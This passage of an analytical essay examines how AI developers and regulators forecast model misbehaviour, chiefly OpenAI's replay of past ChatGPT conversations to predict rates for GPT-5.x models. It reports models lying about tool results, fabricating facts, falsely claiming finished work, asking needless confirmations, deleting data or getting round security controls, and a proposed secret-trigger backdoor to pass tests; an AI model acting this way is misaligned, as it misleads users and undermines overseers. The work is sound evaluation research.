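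Chan then assumes that a company that cannot predict further tests probably cannot predict real use either. This is plausible, since the further tests are easier to predict because they are limited in scope and the company has a description of them. But a developer might do badly on individual yes-or-no questions and still forecast how many replies in 100,000 will flatter the user, just as an insurer can forecast the number of car crashes quite well without knowing which customers will crash. A regulator interested in ordinary use should probably ask for rates as well as single answers.

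It is much harder to defend the assumption that a company that predicts further tests well can also predict real use. Yet a regulator reassured by a good score would be relying on that assumption. Chan says his proposal addresses only how a model will behave in a given situation, not which situations will arise. Predicting Bing's behaviour perfectly in short sessions would not have prepared Microsoft for the way people used it.

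Even in situations a company expects, the patterns it found in testing may not hold. Ho shows how this can happen in *Measuring predictability of persona evaluations* (2024), a small project that Hubinger supervised. Ho asked a range of models yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they would say it is important to be kind to others, then predicted each answer from the same model's answers to the most similar questions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real answers, but the correlation fell by about 0.2 when Ho used only fairly distant matches.

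Next, Ho put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of every question. For most models, answers to the ordinary questions predicted the new answers poorly, and on traits that had changed a lot, such as agreeableness, they sometimes predicted the wrong direction. They still predicted well on traits that the phrase hardly affected. Ho could predict the new answers much better from answers to other questions with the same phrase.

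These results support both of Hubinger's doubts. Ho's method worked well on familiar questions without any understanding of why a model answered as it did, and this success did not carry over when the prompt changed. However, the altered questions were measurably less similar to the stored ones, so a developer using the method would have had some warning that its predictions had become less reliable.

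Researchers are now trying to automate such forecasts. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) sets the task of watching a reasoning model answer a prompt once, then predicting how consistently it would repeat that answer or how easily a change of wording would alter it. The forecast must be made without running the model on any related prompt. A company that handles millions of requests could use such forecasts to decide which answers a person should review. But if it used the same tool to pass a prediction evaluation, the regulator would learn more from a good score about the tool than about the company's understanding.

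A poor score therefore deserves more weight than a good one. A regulator has reason to be cautious if a company cannot predict how its chatbot will behave in tests that the regulator has described in detail. If the company predicts well, the regulator has learned something about situations like those in the tests, but rather little about other situations.

### Objections and incentives

Chan himself doubts whether prediction evaluations are worth the trouble. A developer that is unsure of its model could run more tests without forecasting the results. If the model passes them all, the developer may be justified in thinking it safe, even if some results were surprising. But a prediction evaluation requires the additional tests anyway, so forecasting adds little work. It also shows which results were surprising, and a developer that is often surprised by test results should expect more surprises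 when people use the model.

A more serious possibility is that nobody can predict these results well. If all developers predict about equally badly, their scores will not help a regulator decide which companies to trust. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, see a similar problem in forecasts of future models' capabilities. They argue that companies should have to justify the assumption that such forecasts are accurate. A good track record would help, but in 2024 they found that none existed, and they warned that there might be few generations of models left to build one before models become dangerous. Regular prediction evaluations would at least start such a record.

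Penalties can also distort the forecasts. Underestimating a dangerous capability may be more harmful than overestimating it, so a regulator might punish underestimates more heavily. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to score anything from 40 to 80 on a test of hacking skill. If the regulator deducts the same amount for each point of error in either direction, the developer does best to forecast 60. If the regulator deducts three times as much for underestimates, the developer does best to forecast 70, although it has learned nothing new about the model.

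Chan suggests that regulators could also judge the reasoning behind a forecast, or penalise companies that repeatedly overestimate. Another option is to score probabilities by log loss, because a forecaster gets the best expected score under that rule by reporting the probabilities it believes. Regulators could then apply caution separately, when they decide how much risk to accept.

A developer could also tamper with the model. One commenter on Turner's proposal described training a model to give very simple answers unless the prompt began with a secret phrase. The developer could easily predict the simple answers and pass the test, then use the phrase to release a far more capable model. The commenter compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected a test. Chan's procedure is vulnerable to the same trick unless the regulator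 can confirm that the model it tests is the one the public will get.

Finally, another commenter pointed out that Turner's rule, read literally, would allow a company to release a model whose bad behaviour it had accurately predicted. Turner replied that his test was meant to show that a model was predictable, not that it was safe. A prediction evaluation therefore also needs a limit on how much misbehaviour is acceptable. The written forecast would still be useful, because a company that had filed it could not later claim that the behaviour was a surprise.

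### Forecasting capabilities

Developers have much more practice at forecasting capabilities than behaviour. A model gets better at predicting text as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law. A developer can fit the curve to small models and extend it to a large one. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI described forecasting some of the model's results this way. It also reported a task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's overall error can fall smoothly while particular skills appear abruptly.

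Later research has confirmed that particular skills are harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, changed direction, got worse with scale, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small details of the set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one research group's models followed a clean trend while another's did not, and the groups had used different numbers of answer choices. Many of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome the difficulty.

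Some newer methods seem to work better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes forecasting benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, whereas most earlier methods forecast an intermediate measure first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's future scores from its past ones. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, though its errors on a few tasks could still be large.

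People outside the companies have also forecast benchmark scores with some success. *AI forecasting two years in* compares one forecaster's predictions from July 2022 with the best results a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Both results fell near the middle of the range he had expected. For a larger survey, 421 people forecast the best scores that any model would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

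| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

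The forecasters did less well on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but Epoch AI found from the forecasters' comments that many had underestimated how much a model could help someone without expertise.

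If outsiders can forecast benchmark scores, a developer must forecast them better to show any special understanding. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the possible scores missing. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the differences between models on the benchmarks the models shared. They then predicted the results of 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores. Half of their predictions were within 4.83 points of the published score. Different testing software alone can change a score by more than 5 points, so a developer could hardly be expected to do much better. A developer that ran five benchmarks and predicted the rest to within 5 points would have shown no more understanding than an outsider could get from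 public scores.

Capability forecasts can still be useful for oversight. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that companies state a model's expected capabilities before training begins. Governments could then check whether the forecast fits the planned data and computing power, and later compare it with the results.

Forecasters have less evidence for predicting behaviour than for predicting capabilities. Capability scores tend to rise together, and developers are trying to raise all of them. Flattery has no comparable trend, because a developer can increase or reduce it by changing a reward or a few lines of instructions. Mathematics and coding scores would not have helped anyone foresee the goblins. Rates of misbehaviour also depend on what users ask, so OpenAI used past user conversations for the forecasts it made and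 scored for GPT-5.4.

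## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

In a deployment simulation, a developer has an unreleased model respond to users' past conversations and counts the bad replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Three of them had written about an earlier form of the method in a December 2025 post about "production evaluations" on OpenAI's alignment blog.

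OpenAI uses the count directly as its forecast because past conversations, unlike its hard-case tests, contain ordinary and difficult requests in roughly the proportions users send them. If the new model writes 25 hateful replies in 100,000 replayed conversations, OpenAI forecasts 25 per 100,000 after release.

The researchers cite Chan's proposal for prediction evaluations, but they set the developer an easier task. The developer runs the model on a sample that resembles real use and reports what it finds, whereas under Chan's proposal it would have to predict the results without running the tests. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the sample and the software were realistic, but not that anyone at OpenAI understands why the model behaves as it does.

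### The five steps

1. **Sample past conversations.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes whatever followed.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The unreleased model receives the same conversation and writes its own reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
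3. **Audit for new misbehaviour.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. **Freeze the forecasts.** OpenAI adds anything important from the audit to its list of categories and fixes the instructions for its graders, which are models that label each reply. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that category.
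5. **Measure again after release.** OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close each forecast came.

Suppose a user spent four messages planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to check whether a museum opens on Mondays. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to and including that question and answers it. If GPT-5.4 makes up a search result, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

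The old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation and the new model adds only one, so the simulation can't show how the user would have responded to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result is reassuring for behaviour that shows up in a single reply, but it is weaker evidence about a model that gradually changes what people ask, as a very flattering one might over several weeks.

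### Conversations, categories and graders

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which write a chain of thought before answering. Software removed names and other identifying details before the researchers used the data.

The researchers included only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and other companies' products that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to fairly ordinary text conversations. People who upload contracts or opt out of data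 sharing may use ChatGPT quite differently, but the study's data can't show whether they do.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, sexual content, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing it. None of the 20 is flattery as such, so the forecasts might have missed a repeat of the GPT-4o episode unless the audit caught it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, notes that the method could measure any property of a model's replies. With a suitable grader, it could have measured how often a model mentioned goblins.

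GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading, so a forecast of lying about tools is a forecast of how often GPT-5 Thinking will apply that label. If it misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast may look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they accept that the labels may contain errors.

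Some categories also depend on the model's chain of thought. A reply counts as fabricating facts only if the chain of thought indicates that the model is presenting something as true when it is not, so honest mistakes don't count. Changes in how models reason can therefore affect the grades. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A fall in measured dishonesty between two such models could mean that the newer one is more honest, or only that its chain of thought contains less evidence of dishonesty.

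### Scoring the forecasts

For each category, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. They call the result the symmetric multiplicative error, and a perfect forecast scores 1×. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 25.1 replies per 100,000 and the observed rate was 39.0, so the error was 39.0 ÷ 25.1, or about 1.6×. A forecast of about 61 would have been too high by the same factor.

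The ratio is unusable if a grader finds no cases, because one of the rates is then zero. To avoid this, the researchers add half a case to every count and one to the number of replies. A category with no cases in 100,000 replies then gets a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

They compared the simulation with two baselines. One used the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards, which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. To convert scores on these prompts into rates for ordinary use, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category to the logarithms of the scores and production rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's rate from its score. Each line was fitted to only three points, and the prompts covered only nine of the 20 categories. For hateful content, this baseline forecast a rate of 18.6 per 100,000, which was off by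 a factor of 2.1.

The other baseline assumed that each rate would match the previous model's. GPT-5.2 had written 17.9 hateful replies per 100,000, so this forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.2. Making the forecast takes almost no extra work, since OpenAI has to measure the old model's rate anyway.

For the formal comparison, the researchers used log loss, the rule that Carlini's forecasting game used. A forecast rate *p* is treated as the probability that any given reply will be bad. If the observed rate is *q*, the average loss per reply is:

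−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

This rule gives much more weight to common misbehaviour. A twofold error in forecasting a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies adds about 100 times as much loss as the same error for one that occurs 3 times. The researchers chose the rule because it suits statistical testing, though they say multiplicative error is closer to what they care about.

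### Results for GPT-5.4

The table gives ten of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
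| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

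The simulation was best at forecasting lying about tools, which includes misreporting what a tool returned as well as inventing results. The rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Developers could not have predicted that increase from the old model's rate. The simulation was worst at forecasting calculator hacking, in which a model does sums in the web browser and passes them off as searches. It forecast a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled.

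Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The researchers had predicted a lower average loss, and their test of that prediction gave a *p*-value of about 0.66. (If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.) The median error, calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories, was about 1.5× for both methods.

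Under this scoring rule, the comparison of average losses depended heavily on about three common categories out of twenty. If the researchers had left out fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. Leaving out lying about tools instead would have more than doubled the margin by which the simulation lost.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism would also get a high correlation.

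The simulation had a lower loss than the hard prompts in six of the nine categories the prompts covered. The clearest difference was in help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts in this category, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. A model can pass every hard case in a test and still misbehave in ordinary conversations. The hard prompts were closer on harassment, where they forecast 47.6, the simulation forecast 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4.

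### Predicting the direction of change

A company deciding whether to release a model may care less about the exact rate of a problem than about whether it will get better or worse. For rates that changed by at least 1.5× from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. Both methods wrongly forecast less disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, which was the simulation's only mistake. The rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

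These 13 cases come from three releases and the nine categories that both methods could forecast. Only four concern GPT-5.4, the one release whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing the outcomes. The simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts in two. Three of the hard prompts' six mistakes were on extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer, so the test predicted no change. For changes smaller than 1.5×, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

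The same cut-off makes the simulation look better against the assumption of no change. That assumption's error equals the change in the rate, so selecting the categories with large changes selects its worst forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the assumption in 8 of those 11 categories, and in 3 of the other 9, where the assumption was bound to do well.

Before release, a company can't know which rates will change a lot, only which changes its simulation predicts. The simulation predicted that rates in eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's production rates by a factor of at least 1.5. It got the direction right in five categories, and its estimate was closer than the old rate to the actual rate in only four. It predicted improvements in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but all three got worse.

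Comparing one simulation with another avoids some of these mistakes. The simulated rate of harassment was too low for both models, at 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. A developer comparing them would have predicted almost no change, which was nearly right. The researchers used this kind of comparison to predict whether rates would rise or fall.

Public accounts have mostly repeated the 92%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports it with the 54% for hard prompts but leaves out the comparison with the previous model's rate. A forum summary with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study alone. OpenAI's announcement reports that the simulation beat both baselines on large changes but omits that it did not beat the simpler baseline overall.

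### The preregistration

The researchers publicly filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes. Preregistration stops researchers from seeing the results first and then choosing whichever measure makes their method look best. But they revised the forecasts once and later corrected the baselines, so the paper's appendix gives three sets of results.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release according to the paper. Elsewhere, the paper says the period over which they measured outcomes began on 12 March, seven days after release, which would put the release on 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because that period had not yet begun when they filed, so they could not have seen its outcomes. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts with the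 same categories, hypotheses and tests. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

They then found two errors in what they had filed. One was in the code that produced the hard-prompt forecasts, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error: they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The rate for GPT-5.4 turned out to be 322.3, so the wrong figure made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was.

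| Forecasts | *p*-value against no change | *p*-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers calculated these values from the difference in loss between the two methods in each category. If neither method is better, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, so they computed the average difference for every possible combination of signs. Nine categories allow 512 combinations. In the corrected analysis, 24 of them favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did, which gives a value of 24 ÷ 512, or 0.047.

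At the usual threshold of 0.05, the March forecasts beat neither baseline. The April forecasts clearly beat the hard prompts, but part of that advantage came from the coding error. The corrected p-value is just under the threshold, and the researchers say the result should not count as confirmatory because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three sets, including a correction that made their method look worse. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, but the accurate forecast for lying about tools comes from the April set.

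### Why the forecasts were wrong

A simulation can go wrong because the replayed conversations differ from those users have with the new model, or because the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own users' conversations. Any difference between these results and GPT-5.4's real rates had to come from the simulation itself, while the change in conversations had to explain any difference from the original simulation.

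The simulation itself caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. In some categories, simulation error and error from other sources partly cancelled out, so a forecast could be close even when the simulation was unrealistic.

The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce. A model that searches the web in April won't get the results it would have got in January, and an unreleased model can't safely change real files or send real messages. OpenAI has begun using another model to imitate the tools' responses.

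The largest errors seem to be engineering problems, which is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict its users. But the four models in the study came out within about seven months of one another and did broadly similar things. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a large change in what a model can do. A new ability may attract requests that no past conversation contains, just as Bing's first users had a kind of conversation with it that Microsoft had not planned for.

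In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour also varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to get wide coverage, but now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Finding calculator hacking

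Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in step three can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period they studied. Their automated audit detected it when they had GPT-5.1 answer conversations from GPT-5's users. Those conversations included the kinds of request that triggered the behaviour in GPT-5.1, even though they contained no examples of it. Replaying them therefore has an advantage over using prompts taken from earlier models' failures.

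The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran this audit. They describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. They also preregistered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new misbehaviour above a very low rate, and an audit of its real conversations found none. This fits the prediction, but since there seems to have been no new misbehaviour, it could not test whether the simulation would have detected any.

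The audit showed that the simulation could have alerted OpenAI to calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Two releases later, however, the simulation forecast that the problem had almost disappeared when it was getting worse. A simulation's warnings may be more reliable than its all-clears, at least for behaviour that involves tools.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI included experimental estimates of this kind in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives a fuller set for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on past conversations with GPT-5.5. It forecasts, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies will break the company's harassment policy. To estimate changes between models, the card compares two simulations, which should cancel out errors that affect both.

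On average, OpenAI expected about as much disallowed content from Sol as from GPT-5.5. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims that work was finished. OpenAI concluded that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk, because the rate remained low.

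Some of these changes may be due to chance. OpenAI counted a change as significant if its *p*-value was below 0.1 and did not adjust for the number of categories. If none of the 20 categories had really changed, that rule would still produce up to about two significant results on average.

The card also reports how well a simulation of GPT-5.5 reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for dishonest and similar behaviour. These figures measure how realistic the simulation is. They exclude any error from users changing what they ask, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were.

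That record is still short. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much after making them, and it promised to make such checks a priority. Such changes are understandable in a new method, but they defeat much of the purpose of recording a forecast, because no one can show that a company's forecasts were wrong if it changes its measurements with every release. A company could avoid this by running the old version of the simulation alongside the new one for a release or two.

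The GPT-5.6 card reports no calculator hacking in the simulation. OpenAI had improved its software by then, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, the result still needs confirming with real conversations.

OpenAI has also used the method to forecast how its coding models will behave when its staff use them. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval or getting round security controls, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began using Sol, OpenAI's monitoring found increases of a similar size. The forecast was a useful success, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff using a nearly finished version of Sol, so it was not based only on how staff had used the old model.

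The simulations of staff coding predicted improvements for the GPT-6 models. Besides the fall in serious flags for Astra, OpenAI reports 42 serious flags for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common with Astra, and flags for moving data where it should not go became more common with GPT-6 Sol.

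### Replaying public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders have to take its forecasts largely on trust. The researchers tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and people who got free access in return for letting their chats be published. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

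The forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own data, with an average error of 2.44× compared with 1.75×. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant.

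Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to predict whether a new model will double the rate of a particular problem. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though people wrote these conversations more than a year before that model existed.

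WildChat worked much less well for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six such categories as in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× they give for all eight categories of dishonest and similar behaviour, which include those six, though they may have calculated the two figures differently. The weakness is easy to explain, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

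A public collection also allows comparisons between companies, which cannot share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two methods, though very different, gave the same answer about which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

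This close agreement is odd because a typical WildChat conversation has little in common with a Petri scenario. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as overconfidence or giving in too easily, in which case we can learn little about rare and serious failures from either method. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models when it acts as judge. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

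## How rare a failure testing can detect

If a model gets through 3,000 test conversations without helping someone build a weapon, its developer has learned that this failure is uncommon, though the model may still do it occasionally. The more conversations a model completes without a failure, the lower the failure rate the test can rule out, and a simple calculation gives the limit.

### The rule of three

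Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations. The developer draws *n* conversations independently and at random from the kind the model will have in use. Each one goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean test counts against any failure rate that would make such a result unlikely, and the usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%. The borderline rate is therefore the one for which

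(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After no failures in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below this limit, or zero. If the test produces one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

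For 3,000 conversations with no failures, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or 100 per 100,000. That is high compared with the rates OpenAI measured in ChatGPT. Its grader flagged 39 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as hateful. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 replies would contain no flagged replies about 31% of the time. For extremist content, the rate was 4.6 per 100,000, and a sample of the same size would contain none 87% of the time.

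The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Repeating prompts can also weaken the result. A developer that runs 30 prompts 100 times each has 3,000 replies but has learned very little about how the chatbot responds to other prompts.

Williams and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study, give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The probability that it appears at least once in a test of 1 million conversations is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. The developer would need to test 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

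In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times a day. The service would take less than 15 minutes to handle as many conversations as the whole test included. If the test of 1 million found no failures, the developer could conclude only that the rate was probably below 3 per million, which would still allow up to 300 failures a day.

### OpenAI's threshold for new misbehaviour

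Williams and colleagues applied similar reasoning to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet thought of. They had predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind above a certain rate, so they had to work out how common a new kind would need to be for their audit to almost certainly find it.

They sampled about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that the audit would find any new type of misbehaviour that appeared in at least ten of them. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. Split equally among ten types, that 5% allows each a 0.5% chance of appearing in fewer than ten conversations.

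The number of times a rare behaviour appears in a large sample varies around its average according to the Poisson distribution. If the average is 10, the sample will contain fewer than 10 cases nearly half the time. The average has to reach 20 before that chance falls to 0.5%. Twenty cases in 700,000 conversations is 2.9 per 100,000, which is the study's threshold. The table shows how each requirement raises the threshold.

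| Requirement, with 95% confidence | Average number of cases needed | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One type appears at least once | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| One type appears at least ten times | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Each of up to ten types appears at least ten times | 20.0 | 2.9 |

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. If its assumptions hold, GPT-5.4 probably had none more common than 2.9 per 100,000 in the traffic OpenAI sampled. On the imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 2,900 times a day. GPT-5.2's extremist content, at less than 1 per 100,000, was well below the threshold. OpenAI could measure it because it used a grader for that content, but a new problem that rare could have gone unnoticed.

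The weakest assumption is that the audit finds every type that appears ten times. Calculator hacking, the one new type the audit is known to have caught, is weak evidence for this assumption, because at GPT-5.4's rate it would appear about 246 times in 700,000 conversations. If the audit had only an 80% chance of noticing a type that appears ten times, it would miss about one in five new behaviours at that threshold.

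The result also came too late to affect the release, because the conversations took place 7 to 21 days after it. Before a release, a developer can audit only simulated replies. With 200,000 of them, roughly the number of conversations the study took from GPT-5.2, the threshold under the same requirements would be 10 per 100,000.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced this difficulty decades ago. For civil transport aeroplanes, the most commonly quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A chatbot's very low failure rate also becomes a real risk when enough copies run for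 long enough.

In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such reliability. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

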